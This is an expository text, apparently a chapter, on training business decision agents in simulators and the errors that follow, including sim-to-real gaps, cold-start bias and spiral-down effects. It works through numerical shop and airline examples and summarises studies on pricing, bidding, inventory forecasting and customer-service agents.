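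Later work on bidding has moved much of the training onto live data. Mou and colleagues collected data from 10,000 advertisers, keeping bids close to those of a policy already in use, and retrained on the results. Over four versions, the new policy's advantage over a simulator-trained one rose from 3.20 to 3.75 percent of value won. In *Trajectory-wise Iterative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Auto-bidding*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024) collected a day of data from 20,000 campaigns in each round, then compared the retrained policy with a fixed one on 1,500 campaigns for ten days. The gains in the four rounds were 1.82, 2.21, 2.94 and 3.59 percent.

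The fixed policy in that comparison was trained on past records, so the gains show the value of fresh data, not the damage done by a simulator. Mou and colleagues also started from a policy trained in a simulator, and Li and colleagues suggest doing the same. Live data include rivals' reactions only to the campaigns in the experiment, so prices may move further if the platform later gives the policy to every advertiser.

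### Pricing agents that met unfamiliar rivals

A simulator that includes a reacting rival can still mislead if real rivals react differently. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) tested this with pairs of Q-learning agents. Each agent sells one product, and customers buy one of the two products or nothing, according to a logit formula. In every round, each agent sees both prices from the previous round and picks one of 20 prices. It tries random prices often at first and rarely later. Training stops when neither agent's preferred choices have changed for 100,000 rounds.

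The study measures profit with an index that is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the level the two sellers would reach by setting prices jointly. After training, the index was between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the sellers' costs. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, the other did the same, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Economists call this tacit collusion because it keeps prices high without communication.

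The researchers then took one agent from each of two training runs and had them compete. The runs had the same costs, demand and learning method, and differed only in the random seed. With learning switched off, the index fell to about zero and stayed there, however long the agents played. When the new rival also had different costs from the training partner, the index was on average 72 percent lower than in training.

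The agents had adapted too closely to their training partners. Many patterns of retaliation and return can sustain the same high price, and each pair had learned its own pattern. One pair went back to the high price from any starting point, while another pair trained to the same price could get stuck at other prices after a disturbance, even when its agents were still playing each other.

This result affects any profit forecast from agents trained against each other. In the shop's market, each of the two shops would earn 444 a day under competition and 800 if they set prices jointly. With an index of 0.8, the simulator's forecast is 444 + 0.8 × 356 = 729 a day. If the real rival uses an agent from a different training run, that forecast is 285 too high. Longer training wouldn't help, because these agents had already converged. Training against the real rival's agent might help, but a firm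 normally has no access to it, and the law restricts coordination between competitors.

Collusion did survive in another experiment, where the agents had simpler strategies because each saw only its own previous price. High prices emerged only at some cost levels, mainly the higher ones, but at every level the index was almost the same against an unfamiliar rival as in training. That makes a firm's forecast more reliable, whether the profit is high or low. It is also a warning for competition authorities, and Eschenbaum and colleagues suggest they watch for firms that coordinate on how they design their algorithms.

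Continuing to learn in the live market could raise or lower an agent's profits. When the original agents kept updating against their new rivals, without random trials, they returned to fairly high profits. But their training had taken over two million rounds on average, or almost four years at one price change a minute, and recovery was also slow. For the agents with simpler strategies, further updating reduced profits. The study used only simulated markets with two sellers running the same algorithm, so it does not show how such agents would fare against a human manager or a simple price-matching rule.

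### Simulated customers

Customers are harder to simulate than a single rival. When Shi and colleagues built Virtual Taobao, all their records came from customers who had faced one fixed search strategy. A model fitted only to those records could fail once the strategy changed. They therefore trained a model of the search engine alongside the customer model, so that the artificial customers would learn to respond to a range of strategies.

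This reduced the problem but did not remove it. Virtual Taobao behaved more like the real site when the new search policy was close to the old one, but such a policy brings little improvement. Shi and colleagues did not have the old policy for comparison, so they limited the size of the new policy's actions. Their artificial customers behave according to who they are, what the search engine does and which page they are on. These customers do not learn over several months, so a simulator of this kind would miss the shoppers who start waiting for Friday's discount.

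Language models can now play customers in conversation. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei et al., 2026) describes a customer-service agent that handles complaints about food orders in seven regions for the Chinese delivery company Meituan. Each simulated customer has a goal, some initial knowledge and a set of possible reactions, which become available only after the customer has seen a particular signal. For example, a customer complains that an order has not arrived. The customer can reply that nothing came only after the agent has looked up the order and said it was delivered. A separate program keeps the order records and changes them only when someone takes an action, so the agent can't pass a test by just claiming to have issued a refund.

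Meituan tests new versions of the agent on these simulated customers and trains it mainly on its failures with real ones. The comparison between simulated and live results covers six versions, which served real customers one after another between July and October 2026. The combined score in the table averages the share of simulated cases the agent passed and the share of those conversations in which a separate inspection confirmed no fault.

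| Version | Simulated cases passed | Combined score | Live satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.00% | 93.29 | −4.57 points |
| V1 | 93.12% | 94.39 | −8.02 points |
| V2 | 94.58% | 94.93 | −4.87 points |
| V3 | 95.30% | 95.42 | −3.13 points |
| V4 | 95.17% | 95.53 | +0.34 points |
| V5 | 94.10% | 96.07 | +1.73 points |

*(GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model that Meituan had been using, served other customers in the same periods.)*

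The share of simulated cases passed correlates only weakly with live customer satisfaction, with a rank correlation of about 0.4. The combined score correlates more strongly, at about 0.8. Both figures are uncertain because they are based on only six versions. The combined score and satisfaction also mostly rose over time, so they would correlate even if neither influenced the other. GPT-5.4 passed 96.8 percent of the simulated cases, 2.7 percentage points more than V5, but real customers were at least as satisfied with V5.

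The simulated test checks whether the agent followed the rules and resolved the case, while real ratings also depend on tone, speed and whether the food was cold. Jiang and colleagues warn that the simulated results do not extend to real customers' satisfaction, and they compare every new version with GPT-5.4 on live traffic before promoting it.

The use of simulated users is growing faster than the evidence for their accuracy. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on recommendation systems built around language-model agents. The share of papers in which agents play users rose from 13.3 percent in 2024 to 24.7 percent in 2025, and the survey lists the calibration of such users as an unresolved problem. Meituan's comparison tests them on single conversations, which are easier to simulate than repeated interactions. A real customer who learns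 that complaining twice brings a refund may complain twice next time and tell friends to do so, but a simulated customer that exists for one conversation cannot.

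## Cold-start bias

A business depends most on its simulator just after a launch, when it has few real results to check the forecasts against. Cold-start bias is the systematic error in early decisions caused by using the simulator's numbers, or another product's, in place of the missing data. Researchers use "cold start" for three situations, and the error has a different source in each.

A new product or customer has no history. If the shop adds a second product, the owner has to guess its demand from that of the first, and the bias is the difference between the guess and the actual demand. If the first product sells 40 units at a price of 30 and the second sells 20 at that price, the owner's guess is 20 units too high.

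A new policy has no on-policy data, meaning data produced by its own decisions, even if the product has years of records. If a shop's old rule ordered 60 units every morning and the new policy orders 420 every Monday, a staffing forecast trained on past deliveries would still predict 60 units for Monday. The forecast is biased toward the old rule's ordering pattern.

An agent that keeps learning after launch needs a first estimate of what each action earns, and often takes it from the simulator. Parikh and colleagues model a learner that starts with estimates centred on the simulator's numbers and updates them as real results arrive. Cold-start bias is the part of the simulator's error that remains in the estimate. It shrinks as real results accumulate, except for actions the agent never tries.

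### Thirty simulated days

Suppose the shop's agent may charge only 20 or 30, and the real demand slope is 4, as in the earlier example. A price of 30 then sells 20 units and earns 400 a day, against 600 at the old price, but the simulator predicts 40 units and 800. The owner has the agent treat this prediction as if it were 30 days of real sales. After n real days at 30, the agent's estimate is

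estimated sales = (30 × 40 + n × 20) / (30 + n)

| Real days at 30 | Estimated sales | Estimated profit | Total loss against the old price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 800 | 0 |
| 10 | 35 | 700 | 2,000 |
| 30 | 30 | 600 | 6,000 |
| 90 | 25 | 500 | 18,000 |

The agent stays at 30 until the estimated profit falls below 600, which takes about a month and costs about 6,000. The last row shows what would happen if the agent had no other price to go back to. After 90 days, the estimate is still 5 units too high.

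The loss of 6,000 is the simulator's weight of 30 days times the extra 200 a day it predicted. As long as 30 really is the worse price, a slightly wrong simulator can cost as much during a cold start as a very wrong one. If the shop sold 25 units at that price, it would lose only 100 a day, but the agent would need 60 days to switch prices. If the shop sold nothing, it would lose 600 a day for ten days.

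### How much weight to give the simulator

A weight of 5 days would cut the loss to 1,000, but it would also make the agent easy to mislead with a few days of unusual live sales. Suppose the simulator is right that a price of 30 normally sells 40 units a day, but roadworks outside the shop halve sales in the opening week. With a weight of 5, the agent abandons that price after the sixth slow day. It then collects no more data at that price, so it keeps forgoing 200 a day long after the roadworks end. With a weight of 30, it would keep the price through a month of slow sales.

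A standard statistical rule sets the weight at the variance of daily sales divided by the variance of the simulator's error. If daily sales have a standard deviation of 8 units, a weight of 30 days assumes a typical forecast error of about 1.5 units. Nobody could justify assuming that accuracy for a price the shop has never charged. A typical error of 8 units would justify a weight of one day. The rule also assumes that random variation in sales is independent from day to day. Roadworks break that assumption, so a somewhat higher weight is reasonable. The number of days the simulator has run should not affect the weight. It can generate a million days in an afternoon, and an agent that counted them as real days would need about 2,700 years of live sales to give its own experience equal weight.

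An agent also cannot safely learn from live data how much weight to give the prior data. Cheung and Lyu (2024) prove this in *Leveraging (Biased) Information* by comparing two markets that share the same prior data. Action A is better than action B in the first market, as the data indicate, but B is better in the second. An agent that benefits from the prior data in the first market rarely tries B there. It will also rarely try B in the second market, so it will take far too long to find out that B is better. No algorithm can benefit from the prior data in the first market without risking a worse result in the second than it would get by ignoring the data.

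The solution is to get a limit on the prior data's error from another source. Cheung and Lyu's method builds on a common algorithm that adds a margin for uncertainty to each action's estimate and picks the action with the highest total. Their version calculates two totals for each action, one from real data alone and one from real and prior data pooled, and uses the lower one. The margin for the pooled data includes an extra term, the error limit multiplied by the prior data's share of the pool.

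For the shop, a margin of two standard errors is simpler and smaller than the paper's. After ten real days, it is about 5 units. Adding 30 simulated days to the pool reduces it to 2.5 units, plus three quarters of the limit on the forecast's error. If the real and simulated averages agree, the simulated days help only if the owner can vouch that the forecast is within about 3.4 units of the truth. The forecast is actually off by 20 units, so a limit that covers its error would make the agent ignore the simulator.

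*Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) has the same goal, but for a business that only needs to pick the best option at the end of a test. How cautious the agent should be also depends on how accurate its initial estimates are. In a small artificial experiment in *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that always took the action that looked best kept acting on a wrong early preference. A rule that weighs an action's expected loss against what the agent would learn from it did better. When the initial estimates were already accurate, the standard margin method did best.

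### Robots that got worse as they learned

Neural networks don't guarantee that every real day brings the estimate closer to the truth, as it does in the shop's calculation. The clearest evidence comes from robotics, where *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a remote-controlled race car. Each robot started with a policy that worked in simulation and then kept learning on the hardware.

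Their learning method has two parts. A critic estimates the value of each action, and an actor chooses actions, shifting towards those the critic rates highest. On the real robot, the simulator-trained critic overrates some actions. The actor shifts towards them, taking the robot into situations that the critic has learned even less about, and the critic's errors grow. As and colleagues call this a "downward spiral". In a simulated race car with only mildly altered physics, the standard algorithm lost much of what it had learned.

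Three changes stabilised learning:

- keeping older data, from the simulator or earlier trials, in the training mix and phasing it out gradually
- running the starting policy unchanged for a few trials to collect real data before any updates
- updating the actor only once for every 20 critic updates, and in smaller steps

The last change, slowing the actor, gives the critic time to become more accurate. If each critic update removes a tenth of its error, 90 percent of the error remains after one update but only 12 percent after 20. Without the slower actor, none of the three robots improved, even when they had collected real data first. The arm did not need that initial data, though. With the full method, it learned to grasp a cube almost perfectly after about ten minutes of real practice.

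A person returned each robot to its starting position after every trial. A shop can't be reset this way, so the customers its agent drives away are missing from the next trial. The robots also produced thousands of data points in minutes, while a pricing agent that makes one decision a day would need years to produce as many. A downward spiral could therefore be slower in a business but harder to reverse.

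### Amazon's forecasts for policies without a record

The best business evidence concerns new policies. Amazon's warehouses can receive only a limited amount of stock each week, so the company adds an internal cost to every incoming unit, and its ordering policy orders less when that cost is higher. Planners need to predict how much stock will arrive under a proposed series of costs, but they have records only of how earlier policies responded.

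In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated runs could fill the gap. They replayed past demand, prices and delivery times with the new policy placing the orders, under many randomly generated capacity plans. They trained one neural network on these runs to predict total deliveries, and a second network with the same design on real records of earlier policies. They then compared both networks' predictions with what happened in two completed launches. In the first, a reinforcement-learning policy ordered about 20,000 products for a year in a randomised trial. In the second, a different policy ordered about 100,000 products for three months.

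The table gives the average percentage error of each forecast, so a forecast of 110 truckloads when 100 arrive counts as 10.

| Launch and training data | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4–10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: old policies' records | 15.0 | 14.8 | 15.2 | 16.0 |
| First: simulated runs | 13.3 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| First: simulated runs, corrected | 11.8 | 11.2 | 13.1 | 14.8 |
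| Second: old policies' records | 25.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 25.2 |
| Second: simulated runs | 12.7 | 15.3 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| Second: simulated runs, corrected | 12.6 | 13.0 | 6.9 | 9.7 |

Training on simulated runs lowered the error by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points in the first launch and by 12.5 to 18.7 in the second. The first gain is modest, since each figure has a margin of about 3 points either way and the margins overlap at every horizon. The second gain is much larger than its margins at most horizons. But three months contain only about 13 weekly forecasts, and neighbouring forecasts cover many of the same weeks, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than these margins. Wang and colleagues think the second gain was larger because the new policy differed more from the old ones.

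The simulator reproduced weekly orders for individual products poorly. When Wang and colleagues compared real orders with simulated ones, the slope was about 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match in scale, and the simulated orders explained 24 percent of the variation. Sales matched far better, with a slope of about 1 and 92 percent of the variation explained. Total simulated deliveries were within 12 to 13 percent of the real total when the simulator could use real demand.

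Totals can be right when individual orders are wrong. Suppose the simulated policy orders 100 units of one product and none of another, while the real one orders 50 of each. The slope is 0.5, but the totals match. A warehouse planner, who needs only the total, could rely on this simulator more than a manager deciding how many units of one product to buy. Wang and colleagues suspect that other software changed the orders after the policy placed them, but did not establish the cause.

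The corrected rows use early results from the launch itself. After four weeks, Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line between past forecasts and real deliveries, used it to adjust the next forecast, and refitted it every week. This removed up to 2.5 points of error, mostly in forecasts one to three weeks ahead. In the first launch, it made no difference four to ten weeks ahead. A correction fitted to a few weeks of data can also make forecasts worse. In the first launch, it slightly worsened the network trained on old records. In the second, it reduced accuracy one and two weeks ahead for a version of the forecaster that predicts each product separately and adds up the results.

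The study measures forecasting error, not profit, and both launches used the same kind of simulator. In the randomised launch, demand and delivery times differed slightly between products under the new policy and the rest, so replaying recorded demand and delivery times is only approximately valid. *Ready from Day 1* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by the same team, reports an error of 11.1 percent on real data for a simulator-trained forecaster, against 13 to 24 percent for the alternatives. It covers the same supply chain, so it adds little independent evidence. A company launching a new pricing policy could not replay demand and would have to simulate how its customers respond.

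### Starting from human prices

Alibaba's pricing team on Tmall had no simulator and trained its agents on human specialists' decisions instead. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that each agent could choose only prices between a product's recent minimum and maximum.

The field tests began in July 2018. Liu and colleagues ruled out an ordinary A/B test because it was illegal to show customers different prices for the same item at the same time. Instead, they compared products the agent priced with products of the same brand, category and similar past sales that managers priced by hand.

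In the first test, the agent chose discounts for 500 luxury items, mainly handbags and clothes, while managers priced 2,000 similar ones. Both groups of items earned about the same per visitor in the 15 days before the sale. During the 15-day sale, the agent's revenue per visitor was more than a third higher than the managers'. The agent made a profit per visitor, while the managers, who had cut some prices below cost, made a small loss.

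The second test covered 1,000 everyday products for 30 days, with 3,000 similar products as the comparison. The agent's increase in revenue per visitor over the year before was about five times the managers'. That ratio alone doesn't show how much extra revenue the agent brought in. If revenue per visitor had been 10 a year earlier, increases to 10.01 for the managers and 10.05 for the agent would give the same ratio as increases to 11 and 15.

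The tests were not randomised, and the two groups of products may have competed. A customer who bought a bag the agent had discounted may otherwise have bought one of the same brand at the manager's price, which would exaggerate the agent's advantage. The managers of the everyday products were also easy to beat, since they usually set a price at the start of the month and changed it only if revenue was disappointing. The pre-trained agents avoided a disastrous start, but no group used an agent without pre-training, so the tests did not measure how much the pre-training contributed.

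Human records are also biased. For example, when specialists raise prices in busy weeks, the effect of price is confounded with that of demand. Liu and colleagues trained on each product separately, which left too little data to learn from for slow sellers. The researchers suggest grouping similar products.

### Borrowing from similar products

Borrowing sales records from an old market works if the two markets differ only in their mix of customers. Suppose 6 percent of tourists and 2 percent of locals buy a product priced at 30. A shop with 500 daily visitors of each kind sells 40 units a day. A new branch with 1,000 daily visitors, all local, will sell 20, and the owner can predict this by reweighting the old shop's records. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Contextual Dynamic Pricing* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a pricing algorithm for this case, in which customers of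 the same type respond identically in both markets.

If only 1 percent of the new branch's locals would buy at 30, reweighting still predicts 20 sales when the branch makes 10. *Transfer Faster, Price Smarter* (2025) allows for such differences in taste as long as they follow a structured pattern that the algorithm can learn. In simulations where customers fit the method's assumptions, it cut the total loss from imperfect prices by up to 50 percent compared with learning from one market alone, and the largest gains came where the new market had little data. In a real launch, the owner also cannot know in advance how different the customers are, which is the problem Cheung and Lyu identified.

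### Using the simulator to choose what to try

An agent can also use the simulator to decide which actions to test, and then take its estimates from the live results. This helps when a useful result appears only after a long sequence of actions. Suppose a shop sends each customer offer A or offer B every week, and a customer who gets offer A ten weeks in a row becomes a subscriber. If the shop chose at random, only one customer in 1,024 would get that sequence. If the simulator undervalues subscribers, the policy that performs best in the simulator won't produce the sequence either. But the shop can still use the simulator to find the sequence, then try it on live customers to measure what a subscriber is worth.

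*Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang et al., 2024) presents an algorithm that uses the simulator to train a set of exploratory policies that together reach as many kinds of situation as possible. It runs these policies in the real environment with some random actions added, and learns a new policy from the results. It then tests the new policy against the one that was optimal in the simulator and keeps the better of the two. The paper proves that, as the number of decisions per trial increases, the number of real trials needed grows far more slowly with this method than with adding random actions to the simulator-optimal policy.

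However, the theorem requires a very accurate simulator. With two actions, ten steps and four features describing each situation, the simulated probabilities must be right to within about one part in 80,000. The practical evidence, from robotics, is more encouraging. When a robot arm had to push a puck to the edge of a table, learning from the exploratory policies' data succeeded in all six runs, while continuing to train the simulator-optimal policy on the real arm failed in all six. Mistakes are more serious in a live business, though, because a bad offer can lose a customer, while a failed push wastes only a few seconds.

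*Learning Shortest Paths When Data is Scarce* (2026) applies a similar idea to route planning. Its method starts with a biased simulator and no real measurements, and chooses which road segment to measure next based on the simulated costs and the similarity between segments.

The shop's owner can do this by hand if the agent may also charge 25. Suppose the owner runs the simulator with demand slopes of 2, 3 and 4:

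| Price | Sales with slope 2, 3 or 4 | Profit with slope 2, 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50, 45 or 40 | 750, 675 or 600 |
| 30 | 40, 30 or 20 | 800, 600 or 400 |

Testing a price of 25 would not reduce profit below the old 600, whichever slope is real, whereas testing 30 could lose 200 a day. Ten days at 25 are enough to tell a slope of 4 from a slope of 2. But the test can distinguish only between errors the owner thought to simulate. Like the trial at 22 described earlier, it would miss a rival who takes customers only at prices above 25.

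## Distribution shift after launch

After a few months, a business can recalibrate by refitting the simulator to real results from the agent's own decisions and then retraining the agent. Whether this helps depends on why those results differ from the data used to build the simulator.

### Changes from outside and changes the policy causes

Suppose the simulator correctly predicts daily sales as 100 − 2 × price, and the agent charges 30. If the supplier raises the unit cost from 10 to 14, the owner sees the increase on the invoice, and the retrained agent charges 32. If instead the cost stays at 10 but new houses nearby bring in customers who buy 20 more units a day at any price, sales at 30 rise from 40 to 60. The owner changes the 100 in the equation to 120, and the retrained agent charges 35 and earns 1,250 a day instead of the 1,200 it would earn at 30. Both changes come from outside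 the business, and one round of recalibration deals with each.

The policy can also change the data while the market stays the same. When the shop raises its price from 20 to 30, recorded daily sales fall from 60 to 40, even though customers' tastes haven't changed. An ordering agent that holds less stock than the old rule did runs low more often, and the old records contain few days with so little stock. If customers learn to wait for a discount or a rival matches a price cut, the policy changes the market too.

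*Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2026) contrasts weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather, with a central bank's inflation forecasts, which affect inflation because the bank considers them when it sets interest rates. A business simulator is more like the inflation forecast. If it predicts a stock-out and the shop prevents it by ordering more, the prediction looks wrong even though it was useful.

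A fall in daily sales from 40 to 30 may mean that demand has weakened or that the policy has led customers to delay purchases. Sales records can look the same in both cases. To tell the two causes apart, the owner needs a group of shops or products that still follow the baseline policy.

### A recalibration loop in the shop

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that real customers buy 140 − 4 × price units a day, but the simulator assumes a slope of 2 instead of 4. Nothing changes outside the shop. At the end of each month, the owner keeps the simulator's slope and adjusts its intercept until the equation matches that month's sales. This seems sensible because sales at a single price are enough to fit the intercept but not the slope.

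| Month | Simulator's equation | Agent's price | Predicted sales | Actual sales | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 − 2 × price | 30 | 40 | 20 | 400 |
| 2 | 80 − 2 × price | 25 | 30 | 40 | 600 |
| 3 | 90 − 2 × price | 27.50 | 35 | 30 | 525 |
| 4 | 85 − 2 × price | 26.25 | 32.5 | 35 | 569 |
| Limit | 86.7 − 2 × price | 26.67 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 556 |

In the first month, the shop sells half of what the simulator predicted. The owner concludes that demand is weak, and the agent cuts the price to 25. Sales then exceed the prediction, so the owner concludes that demand has recovered, and the agent raises the price, even though 25 is the best price in the table.

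Each month's prediction error is half the size of the last and has the opposite sign. In the end the simulator predicts sales exactly, so an alarm that watches for prediction errors would not go off, and the price stays at 26.67. The shop earns 556 a day, which is 44 less than before it had an agent and 69 less than it would earn at the best price, 22.50. The final model is performatively stable, like the one in the price-matching rival example, but here nobody reacts to the shop, and the price stays wrong only because the model's slope is wrong.

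Refitting the intercept is still better than doing nothing, since the shop would earn only 400 a day if it kept its price at 30. With a real slope of 3, the loop settles at a price of 28 and earns 648, close to the maximum of 675. With a real slope of 6, the agent keeps alternating between a price of 30 one month, which earns 0, and 20 the next, which earns 600.

The owner could have escaped the loop after two months. Sales were 20 at a price of 30 and 40 at a price of 25, which gives the correct slope of 4. If daily sales have a standard deviation of 8, a month at each price gives the slope a standard error of about 0.4. The prices in months 4 and 5 differ by only 0.63, which raises the standard error to 3.3. An owner who refits the slope using only recent months, to keep the data fresh, would therefore discard the useful evidence.

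### The spiral-down effect

Airlines found a worse version of this loop, in which the error grows with each round of refitting. An airline sells the same seat at different fares and sets a protection level, which is the number of seats it holds back for travellers who pay the high fare. In *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (2006), Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt give mathematical conditions under which protection levels, high-fare sales and revenue all fall over a sequence of flights.

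Suppose a flight has 100 seats and 90 travellers, each of whom would pay 300 but buys a ticket at 200 if one is available. The airline sets each flight's protection level, the number of seats reserved for the high fare, equal to the high-fare sales on the previous flight.

1. The airline protects 60 seats and offers the other 40 at 200.
2. The first 40 travellers take the cheap tickets, and the remaining 50 pay 300.
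3. The forecasting system treats the 50 sales as the demand for high-fare tickets, so the airline protects 50 seats on the next flight and offers 50 cheap ones.
4. Now 50 travellers buy cheap tickets and 40 pay 300, so the airline protects 40 seats.

Revenue falls from 23,000 to 22,000 to 21,000. By the sixth flight, all 90 travellers pay 200 and revenue is 18,000. With no cheap tickets, the airline would have earned 27,000. The flight never sells out, so a correction for sell-outs would change nothing. The forecast eventually becomes accurate, because the airline expects no high-fare sales and gets none.

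High-fare demand depends on how many cheap tickets are on sale, so it is a mistake to treat it as fixed. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004), an early summary of the work, gives an example with random demand. The high fare is 1 and the low fare is 0.7, so the standard method, Littlewood's rule, reserves a seat for the high fare if the chance of selling it at that fare is at least 70 percent. The airline assumes that about 75 customers who want only cheap tickets arrive first, followed by about 75 who want only expensive ones. Under this assumption, it should reserve 70 of the plane's 100 seats. In fact, about 50 customers who want only cheap tickets arrive first, then about 50 who prefer cheap tickets but will pay the high fare, and then about 50 who want only expensive ones. The airline should therefore reserve 95 seats.

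An airline that always protected 70 seats for late, high-fare customers would earn about 91 per flight, compared with nearly 97 at the best protection level. But when the airline adjusted its protection level to fit observed high-fare sales, the level fell from 100 seats to zero, the worst possible value, in all ten simulated runs. At zero, the airline earns about 71 per flight. Censoring causes part of this decline, because a flight that protects 70 seats can't record 80 late high-fare sales. Kleywegt and colleagues note that the level can also fall when the airline observes the customers it turns away.

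The evidence for this effect is mathematical and simulated. Kleywegt and colleagues say that some practitioners know about it, but they report no airline's actual losses. Updating from sales is not always harmful. Van Ryzin and McGill, in *Revenue Management Without Forecasting or Optimization*, prove that protection levels converge to the best levels under a method that adjusts them directly from how often certain groups of seats fill up. Their proof relies on the standard conditions for an optimal protection level, but the spiral occurs when customers don't behave as the standard model assumes.

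The fix is to change the model's structure. In *Revenue Management Under a General Discrete Choice Model of Consumer Behavior*, Talluri and van Ryzin let the probability of buying each fare depend on which fares the airline offers. Fitting such a model to flights with different numbers of cheap tickets could show that all 90 travellers would pay 300.

Stock orders can also keep shrinking. In the earlier example, a shop stocks 60 units and demand is 40 on half of all days and 80 on the other half, so recorded sales average 50. If the owner then stocks 50, recorded sales average 45, and the next order is smaller still. The stock approaches 40 units, although average demand is 60. Pedregal and Trapero (2024), in *Censored Data Forecasting*, simulated a year of daily orders with a standard forecasting method and found the same pattern, with the stock level falling further after each stock-out.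 A version of the method that treats sales on sold-out days as a minimum for demand prevented the decline. Pedregal and Trapero call the uncorrected result unrealistic because any inventory manager would step in, but an automated system lacks that protection if no manager reviews its orders.

### Visible and invisible drift

The shop's owner and the airline recalibrated only from on-policy data. Parikh and colleagues study when such data are enough. In their framework, the simulator is exactly right when the business builds it, but it averages over an unobserved variable, such as the type of customer, whose distribution later changes. They call this drift hidden if the new best action is one the policy does not currently take. They call a hidden drift visible if the on-policy data still determine the new best action, and invisible otherwise.

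Suppose the owner knows that the shop would sell 100 − 2 × price units if all its customers were ordinary, and 140 − 4 × price if all were bargain hunters. Only the mix of customers can change. The agent charges 30 and sells 30 units a day. At that price, ordinary customers would buy 40 and bargain hunters 20, so the mix must be half and half. Demand is then 120 − 3 × price, and the best price is 25. The owner can therefore detect the drift and work out the best price from sales at 30, even though the shop has never charged 25.

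A third possibility is a general slump, in which the shop sells 80 − 2 × price. If sales at a price of 30 fall to 20 units, the cause may be bargain hunters, in which case the best price is 22.50, or a slump, in which case it is 25. No amount of sales data at 30 can distinguish the two causes, but a trial at 25 would, because the shop would sell 40 units to bargain hunters and only 30 in a slump.

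The shop doesn't always need to know the cause. If it can charge only 25 or 30, 25 is better in both cases, so the agent can switch without a trial. Parikh and colleagues prove the general rule that the data determine the mix exactly if the situations and actions already observed respond to the hidden types in enough independent ways. Sales at one price were enough for two types, but three types require sales at two suitably different prices.

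### Lock-in and a loss that grows with the square of time

In some models, such as a table with a separate profit estimate for each price, the result of one action doesn't change the estimate for any other. The agent updates an entry only when it charges that price, so the entry for a price it never charges keeps the simulator's value however much the market changes. Parikh and colleagues call this lock-in. It explains how an agent can recalibrate every day and never correct a wrong estimate.

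To show how much lock-in can cost, they construct a system with two actions. For example, a shop's present display earns 800 a day, and a new one would earn 700. Each day the shop keeps the present display, the new one's potential profit rises by 1, perhaps because customers grow tired of the old one. The policy itself causes this change. After 100 days the two displays are equally good, and from then on the new one would earn more. But the agent keeps earning the predicted 800 a day and never switches.

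If the system runs for 300 days, the best fixed plan switches to the new display on day 200, when it is worth 900, and earns an extra 100 a day for the last 100 days. The agent's loss is 10,000. If the system runs for 500 days, the best plan switches on day 300 and gains 200 a day for 200 days, so the loss is 40,000. The time after the crossing point has doubled and the loss has quadrupled. The theorem states that in such a system the loss is at least roughly

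D × ((T − T₀) / 2)²

where D is the daily improvement in the untried action, T is the length of the run, and T₀ is the time at which the two actions become equally good. Refitting more often doesn't reduce the loss, because the data from the present display contain no sign of the change.

The theorem shows that such systems exist, but most drifts will be less harmful because drift can stop, reverse, or leave the best action unchanged. For small drifts in general, Parikh and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss of an agent that never refits. The limit is proportional to the drift per period and grows with the length of the run.

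### Four strategies and one budget

Parikh and colleagues compare four responses to possible drift. The business can keep the policy that was optimal in the simulator and never refit, or it can refit passively, using only data generated by the policy's own actions. It can also explore continuously, letting the agent try other actions anywhere and at any time, or run bounded experiments, in which randomly chosen actions replace the policy's for a fixed sample of units (shops, machines or products) during a period announced in advance.

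The four strategies can be ranked by how much profit the business budgets to lose by departing from its current policy. A budget of zero allows only the first two strategies, a limited budget allows experiments, and an unlimited one allows continuous exploration. The current simulator estimates the loss before each trial. If it predicts a daily profit per branch of 800 at a price of 30 and 750 at a price of 25, a two-day trial at 25 in ten branches has an expected loss of 10 × 2 × 50 = 1,000.

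An experiment's real cost may differ from what the simulator predicts. Parikh and colleagues prove that the expected real loss from an experiment is at most the budget plus an amount that grows with the number of units tested and the simulator's errors. If the simulator is right, the expected loss is no more than the budget. If it is badly wrong, the limit allows a much larger loss, but the experiment is also most likely to find something useful in that case.

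Experiments also produce data that are easier to interpret. An exploring agent tends to repeat actions that have recently gone well, which biases a plain average of the results unless the analyst corrects for the probability of each choice. An experiment fixes those probabilities in advance, so the plain average is unbiased.

### When a trial is worth its price

If the simulator was accurate when the business built it and nothing has changed since, no strategy can beat the simulator-optimal policy on average, so every trial costs money and gains nothing. After drift, an experiment can beat passive refitting in two situations.

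The first is an invisible drift that makes passive refitting settle on the wrong action, as in the shop that can't tell bargain hunters from a slump. The second is a visible drift that continues while the refitted model lags behind. Suppose sales at the current price rise steadily from 40 to 60 over 100 days. A model that gives every day equal weight estimates 50 when the truth is already 60. An experiment can bring the model up to date sooner if its results count for more than ordinary days. The benefit grows with the number of units that switch to the better action and with how many days earlier they switch.

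When a drift affects only actions the policy never takes, the records look the same whether or not the drift has happened until somebody tries one of those actions, so a business can't detect it for free. Parikh and colleagues show that if nothing has changed, a detector with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of noticing a change costs on average at least 0.75 times the price of a single trial. A real test costs more than this minimum because sales vary randomly, so it needs many trials.

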